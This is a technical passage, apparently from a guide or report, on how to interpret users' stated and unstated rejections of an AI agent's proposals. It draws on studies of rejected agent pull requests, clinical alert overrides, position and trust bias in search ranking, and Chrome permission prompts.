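Several groups have read samples of rejected pull requests to find out why they failed. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no explanation for 59 of 92 rejected changes by Claude Code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% of 654 rejections, and the share was only slightly lower for people's pull requests (62.4%) than for agents' (69.0%). The share of rejections without a clear reason was lower in the samples from *Understanding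 the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026), *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026). *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejections and gave a reason for all 562 that were still accessible.

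| Study | Rejections read | Which changes | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 | 109 each from five agents and from people | 67.9% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | Claude Code only | 64.1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | Bug fixes by four agents | 49.3% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 219 | Security changes by five agents | 38.8% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | Five agents, only changes with a human comment | 33.1% |
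| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | Five agents | No such category |

### Why the shares differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers accepted as a reason. Peralta and colleagues counted a failing automated test as evidence of agent failure, even if no maintainer mentioned it. Nakashima and colleagues relied on the review discussion, so the same change, closed without comment, could count as "agent failure" in one study and "unknown" in the other. Ehsani and colleagues put 99 rejections under failing builds or tests and 228 under "abandoned", meaning no person had meaningfully engaged with the change. "Abandoned" describes what happened to a change, so we still don't know what the maintainers thought of it, as in the other studies.

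The studies also sampled different changes. Peralta and colleagues dropped the 1,249 pull requests that had no human comment, which would have excluded many silent rejections from their count. They also included only projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), where review may be more thorough. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that security changes may get more feedback than others.

The share of rejections left unexplained also depends on the mix of agents. Nakashima and colleagues found no feedback on 82.6% of rejected changes by OpenAI's Codex but on only 49.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. Devin can close its own inactive requests and leave a message giving the reason, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its rejections. The sample had equal numbers of rejections from each agent, although Codex had far more than the others. Weighting each agent by its actual number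 of rejections raises the share of agents' rejections left unexplained from 69% to about 72%.

Of Abujadallah and colleagues' 306 cases, 53 were closed automatically for inactivity rather than rejected. Excluding them raises the share of cases with no clear reason from 49% to 60%.

Even the reasons that researchers find are their interpretations of the record. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for Watanabe and colleagues, 0.61 for Abujadallah and colleagues and about 0.90 for Peralta and colleagues. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the rules in the same way, but they could still be wrong about what the maintainer was thinking. *VeeReview* (2026) points out that Abujadallah and colleagues reconstructed reasons after the decision, and instead classifies evidence that was visible before it.

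How unexplained rejections are counted can change a study's conclusion. Peralta and colleagues attributed 35.7% of rejections to agent failure and 31.2% to workflow causes such as duplicates, inactivity and test submissions. They concluded that agent failure was not the main cause of rejection. But agent failure accounted for 53% of the explained rejections, and if every unexplained rejection was also an agent failure, it accounted for 68.8% of all rejections. The data therefore don't show whether agent failure was the main cause. They also don't show which agent's rejections were more often due to failure, because the possible ranges overlap, at 48% to 83% for Codex and 24% to 55% for Devin.

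### What merge rates leave out

Reviewers may also have objected to a change that was later merged. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged changes and found that 56 of them (15.4%) had needed visible work from reviewers. In half of these, the agent revised the change after feedback, and in the other half, a reviewer added their own corrections. Watanabe and colleagues counted any further modification before merging and found a rate of 45.1%. As with edited drafts, a learner should not record these changes as plain approvals.

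Merge rates also vary with the kind of task. Across 33,596 pull requests, Ehsani and colleagues report the following rates.

| Kind of change | Merged |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% |
| Automated test and release settings | 79% |
| Build settings | 74% |
| Bug fixes | 64% |
| Performance | 55% |

The order is similar in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), where acceptance rates were 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher rates for maintenance work than for features and fixes. Differences in the agents' workloads don't explain the pattern, because every agent in Ehsani and colleagues' data did better on documentation than on bug fixes, by margins from 6 points for Cursor to 28 for Devin.

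Agents may write better documentation than bug fixes, but *Comparing AI Coding Agents* also suggests that maintainers may review documentation less strictly. A learner trained to maximise merge rates would favour documentation in either case. Acceptance varies by type of project too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted 84% to 87% of Codex's performance fixes in content and library projects but only 56% in programming-language projects. Comments might distinguish good work from lenient review if reviewers wrote them consistently.

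### What 30 reasons can show

Suppose that 18 of the 30 reasons in the running log are "wrong time" and 12, including the one for the "too formal" reply to the supplier, are "wrong content". Timing accounts for 60% of the reasons given, but not necessarily 60% of this user's objections, so these counts alone are not enough reason to work on the agent's scheduling first.

Timing could account for anywhere from 18% of all rejections, if none of the other 70 was about timing, to 88%, if all of them were. The 60% figure is only one value in that range.

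Let θ be the true share of rejections that are about timing, v₁ the chance that the user voices a timing complaint and v₀ the chance that they voice a content complaint. Then

θ × v₁ = 0.18 and (1 − θ) × v₀ = 0.12.

As with expired proposals, there are two equations for three unknowns. Every row below produces the same 18 and 12 reasons.

| True share about timing (θ) | Timing complaints voiced (v₁) | Content complaints voiced (v₀) |
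|---|---|---|
| 18% | 100% | 15% |
| 30% | 60% | 17% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 88% | 20% | 100% |

The second row is quite plausible because picking "wrong time" takes one tap, while explaining what is wrong with a draft takes thought. If the user gives a reason for 60% of timing rejections and 17% of content rejections, only 30% of all rejections are about timing, so the builder who started with scheduling chose the smaller problem.

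Dividing one equation by the other shows how the error arises:

odds of timing among the reasons = true odds of timing × v₁/v₀.

In the second row, the true odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and v₁/v₀ is 3.5, which gives the observed odds of 1.5. A builder can narrow the bounds by guessing a limit for this ratio. For example, if the user is at most twice as likely to voice either kind of complaint as the other, θ lies between 43% and 75%. But a ratio of 3.5 would exceed that limit, and the builder couldn't tell from the log.

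Pooling reasons from many users adds another distortion, because some people explain far more often than others. Suppose 100 users reject ten proposals each. Ten of them explain every rejection, and the other 90 explain one in 30. The pool then has 130 reasons, of which 100 come from a tenth of the users. If the builder turns the most common complaints into rules for everyone, those rules will mostly reflect the ten users who explain everything. Giving every user equal weight would help, but no weighting can recover the views of users who never give a reason.

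### How the form affects the reason

Hospitals have collected stated reasons on a much larger scale. When a doctor prescribes a drug that might be dangerous for the patient, the prescribing software shows an alert. If the doctor overrides the alert and prescribes the drug anyway, many systems ask for a reason. Overriding an alert is much like rejecting a proposal to reconsider. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts.

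Requiring a reason does not guarantee a useful one. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals where physicians had to choose a reason from a menu. They chose "physician approved override", which only restates that the physician overrode the alert, in 43.4% of cases, and "no overridden reason selected" in another 37.7%. Physicians typed a reason in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". Making reasons compulsory would fill the 70 gaps in the running log, but probably with whatever took the least effort, which would make the sincere reasons harder to pick out.

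The options on the menu also affect which reason is most common. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 overrides at a different hospital. The most common reason there, at 33.0%, was that the physician would monitor the patient, and only 13% had no reason. The alerts and the doctors also differed, but "physician approved override" could hardly have been the most common reason in Saudi Arabia if the menu hadn't offered it.

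An option's position on the menu can also affect how often people pick it. *Cool stuff and UX resources* describes a web survey experiment by Couper and colleagues in which people most often picked options from the part of the list they could see first. They may have stopped reading early or paid more attention to the first options. Order effects in surveys are not consistent, so a builder can't assume a fixed correction. It is easier to shuffle the options each time and store the order. If people choose "wrong time" much more often when it is at the top, some of those choices are due to its position.

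"Not now" deserves particular suspicion because it is often the easiest option. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 1,243 alerts that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Physicians had to give a reason to override an alert, but not to choose "remind me next visit". They chose it 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they deferred the alert again. Samal and colleagues think some physicians were short of time and others may have used the option as a workaround.

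Those alerts appeared as soon as the physician opened the patient's chart. One physician complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early." The physician objected to the alert's timing and might well have agreed with the treatment an hour later. "Wrong time" in an approval log is similarly ambiguous. The user may mean that the dentist's appointment is at a bad hour, that the assistant should wait until next week to move it, or that they are driving and don't want to be asked. A good menu of reasons would list these separately.

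Politeness may also lead people to choose "wrong time", since it is a gentler refusal than "this is badly written". This is more likely on a public project, where the maintainer may know the developer behind the agent, than with a private assistant. But people may be polite to software too. Farrag cites a study of one Python project in which reviewers responded to agents' contributions with more neutral or positive emotion than to people's.

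Asking for a reason may change whether the user rejects the proposal. Luebker (2021, *How Much is a Box?*) warns that even an optional comment box can make people less willing to cooperate, and tested this in a randomised experiment with 22,306 respondents on a German salary comparison site. If "reject" always opens a comment box and "approve" never does, some users will approve mildly unwanted actions or let them expire to avoid the extra step. The software should therefore record the rejection first, then ask for a reason in a way the user can ignore. A builder can also show the question to a random half of users and compare the two groups' rejection rates.

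### Checking stated reasons against the record

People may also make up a reason after deciding, just to complete the form. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* by comparing doctors' stated reasons with patients' medical records. They took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in 36 US primary care practices. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides medically appropriate and checked whether the record supported the reason.

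| Stated reason | Cases checked | Borne out by the record |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | 35.5% |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | 60% |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | 80.8% |

"Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason and the least reliable. The missing tests don't prove that it was insincere, because some doctors may have meant it and forgotten, and some patients may not have come back for the test. Slight and colleagues also studied the clinicians who overrode the most alerts, and others may be more careful. Still, an estimate of how many patients got follow-up tests would have been badly wrong if it had relied on these reasons.

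The claim about the past held up better than the promises about the future, although it faced a looser check, which tested only whether enough time had passed for the patient to have taken both drugs together. Still, the result suggests giving users options that the agent can verify. The agent can easily check "I've already done it" and "this clashes with another appointment" against a calendar, but not "maybe later".

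### What a reason is good evidence for

A specific reason, such as "too formal", is good evidence that the user read at least part of the proposal and objected to something in it. A rejection without a reason can also come from general suspicion or an accidental tap. A learner can therefore give an explained rejection more weight than an unexplained one if the explanation refers to the proposal, but not if it is filler such as "CCCC".

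A stated reason also shows what the person objected to. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, someone closed a large change "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs". That person objected to the size of the request, and the project may or may not have wanted the code. Ehsani and colleagues found that 142 of their 562 rejected pull requests duplicated work in another pull request. The maintainers may have wanted those changes, in which case a learner that counted the closures as dislike would infer the opposite of what they preferred.

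Reasons can also show whether a rejection is temporary or permanent. One team in Watanabe and colleagues' sample closed a change saying "We might come back to this", while Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who said a change didn't look "like it belongs in our repo". Both count as rejections in the data, but an agent could sensibly raise the first change again and should drop the second. In the running log, "wrong time" means that the user didn't endorse the action at that time, so it isn't evidence against the same action on another day.

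The 30 reasons do not show how common each objection is, and they don't cover approved work, which reviewers also object to. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compares comments on 2,035 merged and 483 rejected agent changes. The merged changes had about 6.0 comments each and the rejected ones about 5.3, and the main theme in both groups was whether the code worked as intended. Testing came up almost as often on merged changes (5.4% of comments) as on rejected ones (6.5%), so someone who read only the rejections might overestimate how much poor testing matters to the decision. The difference was clearer for security, which was a theme in 5.6% of rejected changes and 3.1% of merged ones.

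The builder could easily make the same mistake with the supplier's reply. The user approved 40 email drafts but may have found half of them too formal and sent them anyway because of a hurry. To learn whether formality leads to rejection, the builder would have to compare the formality of the approved and rejected drafts, but the user's comments cover only some of the rejected ones.

### From a reason to a rule

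A builder can still use a single reason immediately by storing it as a narrow rule. The entry for the rejected reply might look like this.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| User's words | "Too formal" |
| Applies to | Replies to this supplier |
| Effect | Write less formally, and keep proposing replies |
| Status | Not yet confirmed |
| Review | After the next five replies |

The entry keeps the user's own words because the agent's interpretation may be wrong. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that reviewers add a short tag such as "risk", "test" or "design", which would make reasons easier to sort. A tag alone would lose important detail, so the log should store both the tag and the user's words.

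The assistant should then ask the user to confirm the rule and its scope. It could offer "just this email", "this supplier", "all suppliers" and "all email", with the narrowest as the default, because an overly broad rule might make an email to the tax office too informal, whereas an overly narrow one means the user has to repeat themselves. The user may confirm without reading, so the assistant should also show how the rule would change the rejected draft.

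To find out how common each objection is, the builder has to ask about the rejections that the user left unexplained. Suppose the assistant picks 35 of the 70 at random, shows each original proposal soon after the rejection and asks for the main reason, with the options in random order. The user says six were about timing and 29 about content. That implies about 12 timing complaints among the 70, so with the 18 already in the log, timing accounts for about 30 of the 100 rejections. The margin of error is about six points, so the result rules out the 60% estimated from the volunteered reasons.

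Even if the user skips five questions and gives six timing reasons and 24 content reasons, timing accounts for at most 40% of rejections, ignoring sampling error. The builder should therefore still work on content first.

These answers are self-reported, but an approval log allows a check similar to the one Slight and colleagues made with medical records. When a user rejects a harmless proposal as "wrong time", the assistant can propose the same action once more at a different time. If the user approves most of these second proposals, the stated reason was probably accurate. The assistant should also repeat a few proposals that the user rejected for other reasons, because people sometimes approve a second request whatever their first objection was. If both groups have the same approval rate, the user probably chose "wrong time" only because it was the easiest button to press.

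## Correcting for the order and wording of proposals

A user who rejects a proposal as "wrong time" may have done so because it came at the end of a long list. A proposal's position in the list, its appearance on the screen and the agent's description of it can all affect the user's answer even when their preferences stay the same. Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, since people click the top results partly because they look there first. Most corrections for order come from research on search engines.

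### The position-based model

Suppose the email and calendar assistant collects its proposals in a daily digest, and unanswered proposals expire overnight. To measure the effect of order, the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether a proposal goes first or fifth. The user approves 60% of the proposals placed first and 24% of those placed fifth. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same mix of proposals, so the difference in approval comes from their position.

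The position-based model puts the whole difference down to examination. For a proposal at place k,

P(approve at k) = eₖ × g.

Here eₖ is the chance that the user examines place k, and g is the chance that they endorse the proposal. In this model, eₖ depends only on the place and g only on the proposal. The average of g is the same in both groups, so it cancels out, and e₅/e₁ = 0.24/0.60 = 0.4.

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel used this model to weight clicks when training a search ranker. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each click at place k by 1/eₖ, the inverse of the probability that the user examines that place. In the digest, a fifth-place approval counts 2.5 times as much as a first-place one. This can reverse a ranking. If the user approves 50% of calendar changes, which always come first, and 30% of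 newsletter cancellations, which always come fifth, the corrected rates are 50% and 75%.

Applying the weight of 2.5 gives the approval rate that a proposal would have had in first place, which is lower than the endorsement rate if the user sometimes skips first place too. In the experiment, the user endorses 75% of the proposals if they examine first place 80% of the time, and 60% if they always examine it. Joachims and colleagues point out that a constant factor doesn't affect which ranking is best, so relative examination rates are enough for sorting a digest. A rule for acting without asking also requires outside evidence, such as a follow-up sample of expired proposals.

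Because an approval log also records rejections, it can be used to test whether a proposal's place affects only whether the user examines it, which clicks alone don't allow. If so, rejections should fall by the same factor as approvals. For example, if fifth-place proposals are approved 40% as often as first-place ones, a user who rejects 10% of first-place proposals should reject 4% of fifth-place ones. If they reject only 1%, they are judging later proposals differently or no longer bothering to press "reject", and a single weight won't correct the log.

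### How well the weights work

Joachims and colleagues first tested their method on simulated clicks, using a Yahoo collection in which people had rated the search results. The simulated user examined the tenth result only 10% of the time, and about a third of the clicks fell on irrelevant results. A ranker trained on the raw clicks hardly improved with more data, because the added clicks had the same bias. The weighted ranker performed almost as well as one trained on the full ratings. But with little data, the ranker trained on raw clicks did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks can distort what the weighted ranker learns.

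The simulation generated clicks from the same model that the correction assumes, so it couldn't show whether real people behave that way. To test this, the researchers ran a live experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. They mixed the results of two rankers, one trained with weights and one without, into a single list and recorded which ranker's results users clicked more. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is a clear advantage, though the test was small and ran on only one site.

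In the simulations, overestimating a small chance of examination did little harm, but underestimating it, which makes the weight too large, could make the ranking worse. A builder who is unsure is therefore safer with the smaller weight. A weight estimated from one person's log will be quite uncertain. With 200 proposals in each position, relative examination could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, which puts the weight between 2 and 3.3.

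### Estimating examination

Random swaps are the most dependable way to estimate examination. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top search result with one from a random place among the first 21, then compared how often users clicked the original top result in its new place and in first place. Examination relative to first place fell to about 0.12 in the lowest places.

Swapping results makes the product worse while the swapping continues. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in email search and file search in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*. Their score was the average of 1/position over the results users clicked, so it falls when users have to look further down the list.

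| Experiment | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top results (three emails or five files) | −14% | −31% |
| Exchange first and second only | −7% | −12% |
| Exchange second and third only | no significant change | no significant change |

Swapping adjacent proposals produced almost the same estimates as a full shuffle, because the ratios for adjacent positions can be multiplied together: e₃/e₁ = (e₂/e₁) × (e₃/e₂). Shuffling a digest probably inconveniences users less than shuffling search results, since they have to decide on every item anyway. An urgent payment should stay at the top, and the estimates then apply only to the proposals the assistant was free to move.

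A builder may already have suitable swaps in old logs. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, 2018) shows how to collect them when a search engine has used several rankers. If one ranker put a result first and another put it fifth, that result can serve as a swap between the two positions. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018) also estimated examination without new experiments, using eBay data. A ranker that used its estimates did better than both an uncorrected ranker and one corrected by expectation-maximisation, the third way to estimate examination. Several versions of an assistant could supply similar comparisons, but only if the version changes were unrelated to what the user wanted. If a new version arrived in the week the user started a new job, the comparison would mix the effect of position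 with a change in what the user wants.

Expectation-maximisation needs no swaps and works on an ordinary log. It alternates between two steps, much as ImplicitRM does for unanswered feedback. Starting from a guess, such as e₅ = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the first step computes the chance that the user examined each proposal. This is 1 for an approved proposal, and for an unapproved one in fifth place it is

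e₅(1 − g) / (1 − e₅g) = 0.2/0.7 = 0.29.

The second step averages these probabilities over all fifth-place proposals to get a new e₅. With 24% approved, this is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.29, or 0.46. The procedure updates g in the same way and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If g stayed at 0.6, e₅ would settle at 0.4, the same as the coin toss gave.

In email search, the same message rarely appears often enough to estimate its own g, so Wang and colleagues predict g from features of the query and the message. They found that this correction improved ranking significantly without randomisation. But like ImplicitRM, their method has to separate two factors when the log records only their product.

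### When place and preference cannot be separated

Suppose the assistant always puts calendar changes first and email drafts fifth, and the user approves 60% of the calendar changes and 24% of the email drafts. Every row below fits these figures exactly.

| Examination of fifth place, relative to first | Endorsement of drafts, relative to calendar changes |
|---|---|
| 40% | 100% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 40% |

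Many learners use a two-tower model, in which one network estimates the effect of place and another estimates the appeal of the content. This model can't distinguish between the rows either, no matter how long the log is, unless some proposals of the same kind appear in both places or a chain of swaps connects the two places. If the assistant swaps proposals between places 1 and 2 and between places 4 and 5, but never between the two pairs, the log contains no evidence about e₅/e₁.

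The problem gets worse if the old order was already good. A ranker that reliably puts the most wanted proposals first leaves few of them further down for comparison. It may also have used information that the log lacks. Suppose the user reads the whole digest and approves 80% of urgent requests and 40% of the rest. The assistant puts urgent requests first but doesn't record which ones were urgent. With no recorded difference between the proposals in first and fifth place, the learner attributes the lower approval rate to position and estimates that the user examines fifth place half as often. It then doubles the weight of fifth-place approvals, which raises the estimated endorsement rate of the less urgent requests from the correct 40% to 80%.

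Treating place as another recorded fact x doesn't solve this. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that a ranker comes to rely on place because it predicts clicks so well. But the ranker has to score new results before they have a place, and its rankings get worse without that input. It is better to continuously randomise the order of a small share of proposals and mark them in the log, so that the builder can check any estimate from the rest of the log against them.

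### When one answer ends the reading

In the position-based model, the user's chance of examining a position doesn't depend on which results are above it. The cascade model, also from search research, describes a user who reads from the top, skips unsuitable results and stops at the first suitable one. The chance that they examine position k is therefore the chance that every result above it was unsuitable.

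This fits an agent that offers alternatives, such as three possible times for a dentist's appointment, and the user takes the first that suits. If each time suits the user with probability 60%, they approve the first 60% of the time, the second 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time and the third 9.6% of the time. The second option's approval rate is the same as that of fifth place in the digest, so a builder could easily apply the same weight of 2.5. But if the first option suits the user only 10% of the time in a busy month, they reach the second 90% of the time and approve it 54% of the time. A weight of 2.5 would then give an impossible 135%. The correct weight is 1/0.9, which gives 60% again.

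Users reading a digest of unrelated proposals are more likely to stop because they run out of time than because they approved one. A long draft near the top may leave no time for the proposals below it. The log should therefore store the whole digest in order, even if the first version of the learner uses only each proposal's position. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the position-based model in practice, because any model in which the quality of earlier results affects whether a user examines later ones needs accurate estimates of that quality, which are as hard to get as a good ranking.

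### Trust in the top place

People may also approve a proposal because it comes first. An eye-tracking study found that search users clicked the higher of two results more often, even when they had looked at both and the two were, on average, equally relevant. Search researchers call this trust bias. A user might similarly assume that the assistant put its best proposal at the top.

Agarwal and colleagues add two quantities to the position-based model. Let tₖ be the chance that a user who examines place k approves a proposal they would endorse after proper thought, and fₖ the chance that they approve one they wouldn't. Then

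P(approve at k) = eₖ × [tₖg + fₖ(1 − g)] = eₖfₖ + eₖ(tₖ − fₖ)g.

The first term, eₖfₖ, consists of approvals that would occur even if the user wanted none of the proposals. Multiplying by a weight can't remove it, so the correction has to subtract it first and then divide by eₖ(tₖ − fₖ). *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes such "affine" corrections, which combine an added term with a weight.

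Suppose the user examines every first-place proposal and half of those in fifth place. They approve every wanted proposal they examine, and they also approve 40% of the unwanted ones in first place but none of the unwanted ones in fifth.

| Kind of proposal | Endorsed | Approved in first place | Approved in fifth place | Fifth place, weighted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar changes | 80% | 88% | 40% | 112% |
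| Email drafts | 20% | 52% | 10% | 28% |

With equal numbers of each kind, the average approval rate is 70% in first place and 25% in fifth, so the position-based model gives a weight of 2.8. Applying that weight produces the last column, where one figure is impossible and the other is too high. No single weight can make the fifth-place rates match the first-place rates, because calendar changes need a weight of 2.2 and drafts need 5.2.

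Random swaps alone can't be used to estimate the added term, because they show how approval changes between positions but not how many first-place approvals the user would stand by. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used expectation-maximisation on logs from Gmail and Google Drive search. They found that most errors were clicks on irrelevant results near the top, while users judged relevant results fairly accurately even lower down. Rankers with the trust correction did better in live tests than rankers corrected for examination alone.

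An agent's builder can get the added term from a random sample of re-judged proposals. If the second judgements give endorsement rates of 80% for calendar changes and 20% for drafts, plotting the first-place approval rates of 88% and 52% against them gives a line with slope 0.6 and intercept 0.4. For any other kind of proposal in first place, subtracting 0.4 from the approval rate and dividing by 0.6 gives the endorsement rate. Fifth place has a different line, with slope 0.5 and intercept 0. The sample must include proposals that the user rejected or never answered, since approved ones alone would make every kind look too popular.

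### Digests and blocking prompts

The direction of the order effect depends on whether the agent stops work until it gets an answer. In a digest, proposals that the user doesn't examine expire, so later proposals look worse than they are. If the agent waits for approval during a long coding session, a user who has stopped reading presses "approve" to let it continue, which makes later proposals look better than they are. Anthropic's testers, for instance, blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

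As in the simple model of reading, the user rejects only proposals they read (with probability eₖ at place k) and don't endorse (with probability 1 − g). The rejection rate at place k is therefore the product eₖ(1 − g), the same form as the approval rate in a digest. The builder should therefore give late rejections more weight and treat the remaining answers as approvals.

Suppose the agent asks for permission to do the same mix of tasks early and late in a session, in random order. 80% of the tasks are routine and 20% are risky. The user reads 50% of the early prompts and 15% of the late ones, and when they read a prompt, they refuse 10% of routine actions and 60% of risky ones. They therefore reject 10% of all early prompts and 3% of all late ones, so the relative examination of late prompts is 0.3 and each late rejection counts 3.3 times as much as an early one.

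| Approval rate | Early | Late | Late, digest correction | Late, rejections weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine actions | 95% | 98.5% | 91.4% | 95% |
| Risky actions | 70% | 91% | 84.4% | 70% |

Under the digest correction, the rise in the overall approval rate from 90% early in the session to 97% late would imply that the user reads late prompts slightly more often, so all late approvals would be reduced by about 7%. The corrected late rate would then be below the early rate for routine actions and still far too high for risky ones. Weighting the rejections restores the early rates, but these are still higher than the endorsement rates of 90% for routine actions and 40% for risky ones, because the user read only half of the early prompts.

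People who must answer a prompt before they can continue don't always approve it. On Android, Chrome's old notification permission prompt blocked the page until the user answered. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues report in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* that the average Android user denied 54% of these requests and granted 23%. On desktop computers, where people could keep browsing, the average user denied 15%, granted 12% and ignored or dismissed nearly all the rest. The researchers think the blocking design strongly influenced these rates, although they couldn't separate its effect from other differences between phones and computers. Developers may respond differently to an agent's requests because they usually want the agent to finish its task, while someone who wants to read a web page has no reason to accept notifications.

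Both cases fit one formula. If d is the chance that the user approves a prompt without reading it, then

P(approve at k) = eₖg + (1 − eₖ)d.

d is 0 in a digest and 1 in the coding example. As users read less, the approval rate moves towards d, so a builder who randomises the order can tell whether d is above or below g from the direction of the change. An assistant that uses both a digest and blocking prompts needs a separate correction for each, so the log has to record whether each proposal appeared in a digest or a blocking prompt.

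### Chrome's quieter prompts

Changing how a request looks can have a larger effect than moving it down a list. Chrome's designers replaced the notification request with quieter versions, such as a small crossed-out bell in the address bar. They first tested these on randomly chosen users of a trial version of the browser. Compared with the old prompt, grants fell by 79% and 93% for the two desktop designs and by 81% to 98% for the three Android designs.

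In a later experiment with more than 40 million users, the quiet prompt had a much smaller effect on grants. By then, Chrome showed it mainly to people who had denied three requests in a row and on websites where unusually many visitors refused. The table shows average rates per user.

| Outcome | Android, old prompt only | Android, quiet prompt in use | Desktop, old prompt only | Desktop, quiet prompt in use |
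|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 20.1% | 19.1% | 10% | 9.8% |
| Denied | 56.1% | 38.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Ignored | 4% | 20% | 39.6% | 44.4% |

Bilogrevic and colleagues summarise this as a fall in grants of about 5% or less. That is correct for the average user, but on the average Android website the grant rate fell by about 9%, from 29.8% to 27.1%. The fall was probably small largely because the quiet prompt was shown mostly to people who were unlikely to grant the request in any form. A builder who relied on this result to give every user a quieter prompt could lose most of the approvals.

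The Android figures also show how a redesign can mislead a learner. Chrome assigned users to the two groups at random, so their preferences were the same. But denials fell by about 18 percentage points and ignored requests rose by 16, presumably because many people who would have pressed "block" no longer had to. For a learner that drops unanswered requests, the approval rate would rise from 26% to 33%, even though users granted slightly fewer requests.

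A later study, *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues), surveyed 13,100 desktop users about Chrome's quiet prompts, and 51% said they hadn't noticed the prompt. This suggests that much of the effect comes from users examining the prompts less, although people's memory of what they overlooked is an imperfect measure.

Chrome's engineers took two precautions that a builder could copy. On websites with high refusal rates, they kept showing the ordinary prompt to a random 30% of users, so they could tell whether visitors' answers had changed. When they trained a model to decide who should get the quiet prompt, they counted only answers to ordinary prompts in each user's history. Otherwise, a lack of response to a barely visible request might have counted as evidence that the user didn't want notifications.

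The trained model's precision was over 99%, judged in hindsight. If this means that users granted fewer than 1% of the requests it quieted, the quieting itself partly produced that figure, because people are less likely to grant a quieted request. Similarly, if an agent moved proposals it expected users to reject to the bottom of a digest, users would be less likely to approve them, and the agent's predictions would look more accurate than they were.

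### The effect of wording

Apps often give a reason when they ask for permission. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested such explanations by showing each of 960 people four imaginary requests for access to a phone's camera, location, microphone or storage, with randomly chosen wording. The last column of the table applies the reported odds to a baseline of about 64%, the rate at which a typical participant would accept the study's plainest wording.

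| Change in wording | Odds of allowing multiplied by | Share allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that no personal data leaves the phone | 1.43 | 72% |
| Reminder that the user can change the setting later | 1.28 | 69% |
| Specific purpose, such as scanning documents | 1.12 (not significant) | 66% |
| "We would like" instead of "permission is needed" | 0.71 | 56% |

The promise had the largest effect, although participants had no way to check it. Naming a specific purpose made people feel better informed but didn't significantly change their decisions. A true promise would be a good reason to allow access, so a rise in approvals doesn't prove that the wording manipulated anyone. But a learner can't treat the difference in approval rates between requests with and without such a promise as a measure of only what people want. The requests were imaginary, and users may respond more or less strongly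 to real ones.

Field data suggest larger differences but are harder to interpret. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of permission requests on live websites with Chrome's records of users' answers. Sites with enthusiastic wording had grant rates 18 percentage points higher than sites with no explanation, after adjustment for the type of permission and other features of the text. In a separate analysis of page design, sites that covered the page with an explanation before or during the request had rates 41 points higher. Sites that warned of the consequences of refusing had rates 20 points lower.

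These comparisons are not experiments, and a site that covers its page with a camera request may be a video-call service that people came to use. The researchers also warn that some users never reach Chrome's prompt because they stop at the site's own message. Suppose 30 of 100 visitors would grant a request. If the site first shows a box with a "not now" button and 50 of the others press it, Chrome's prompt reaches only 50 people, and its grant rate rises from 30% to 60% even though nobody has changed their mind. An agent that asks "Shall I look for flights?" before proposing a booking will raise its approval rate in the same way, so the log should include the preliminary question and its answer.

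### The agent's own summary

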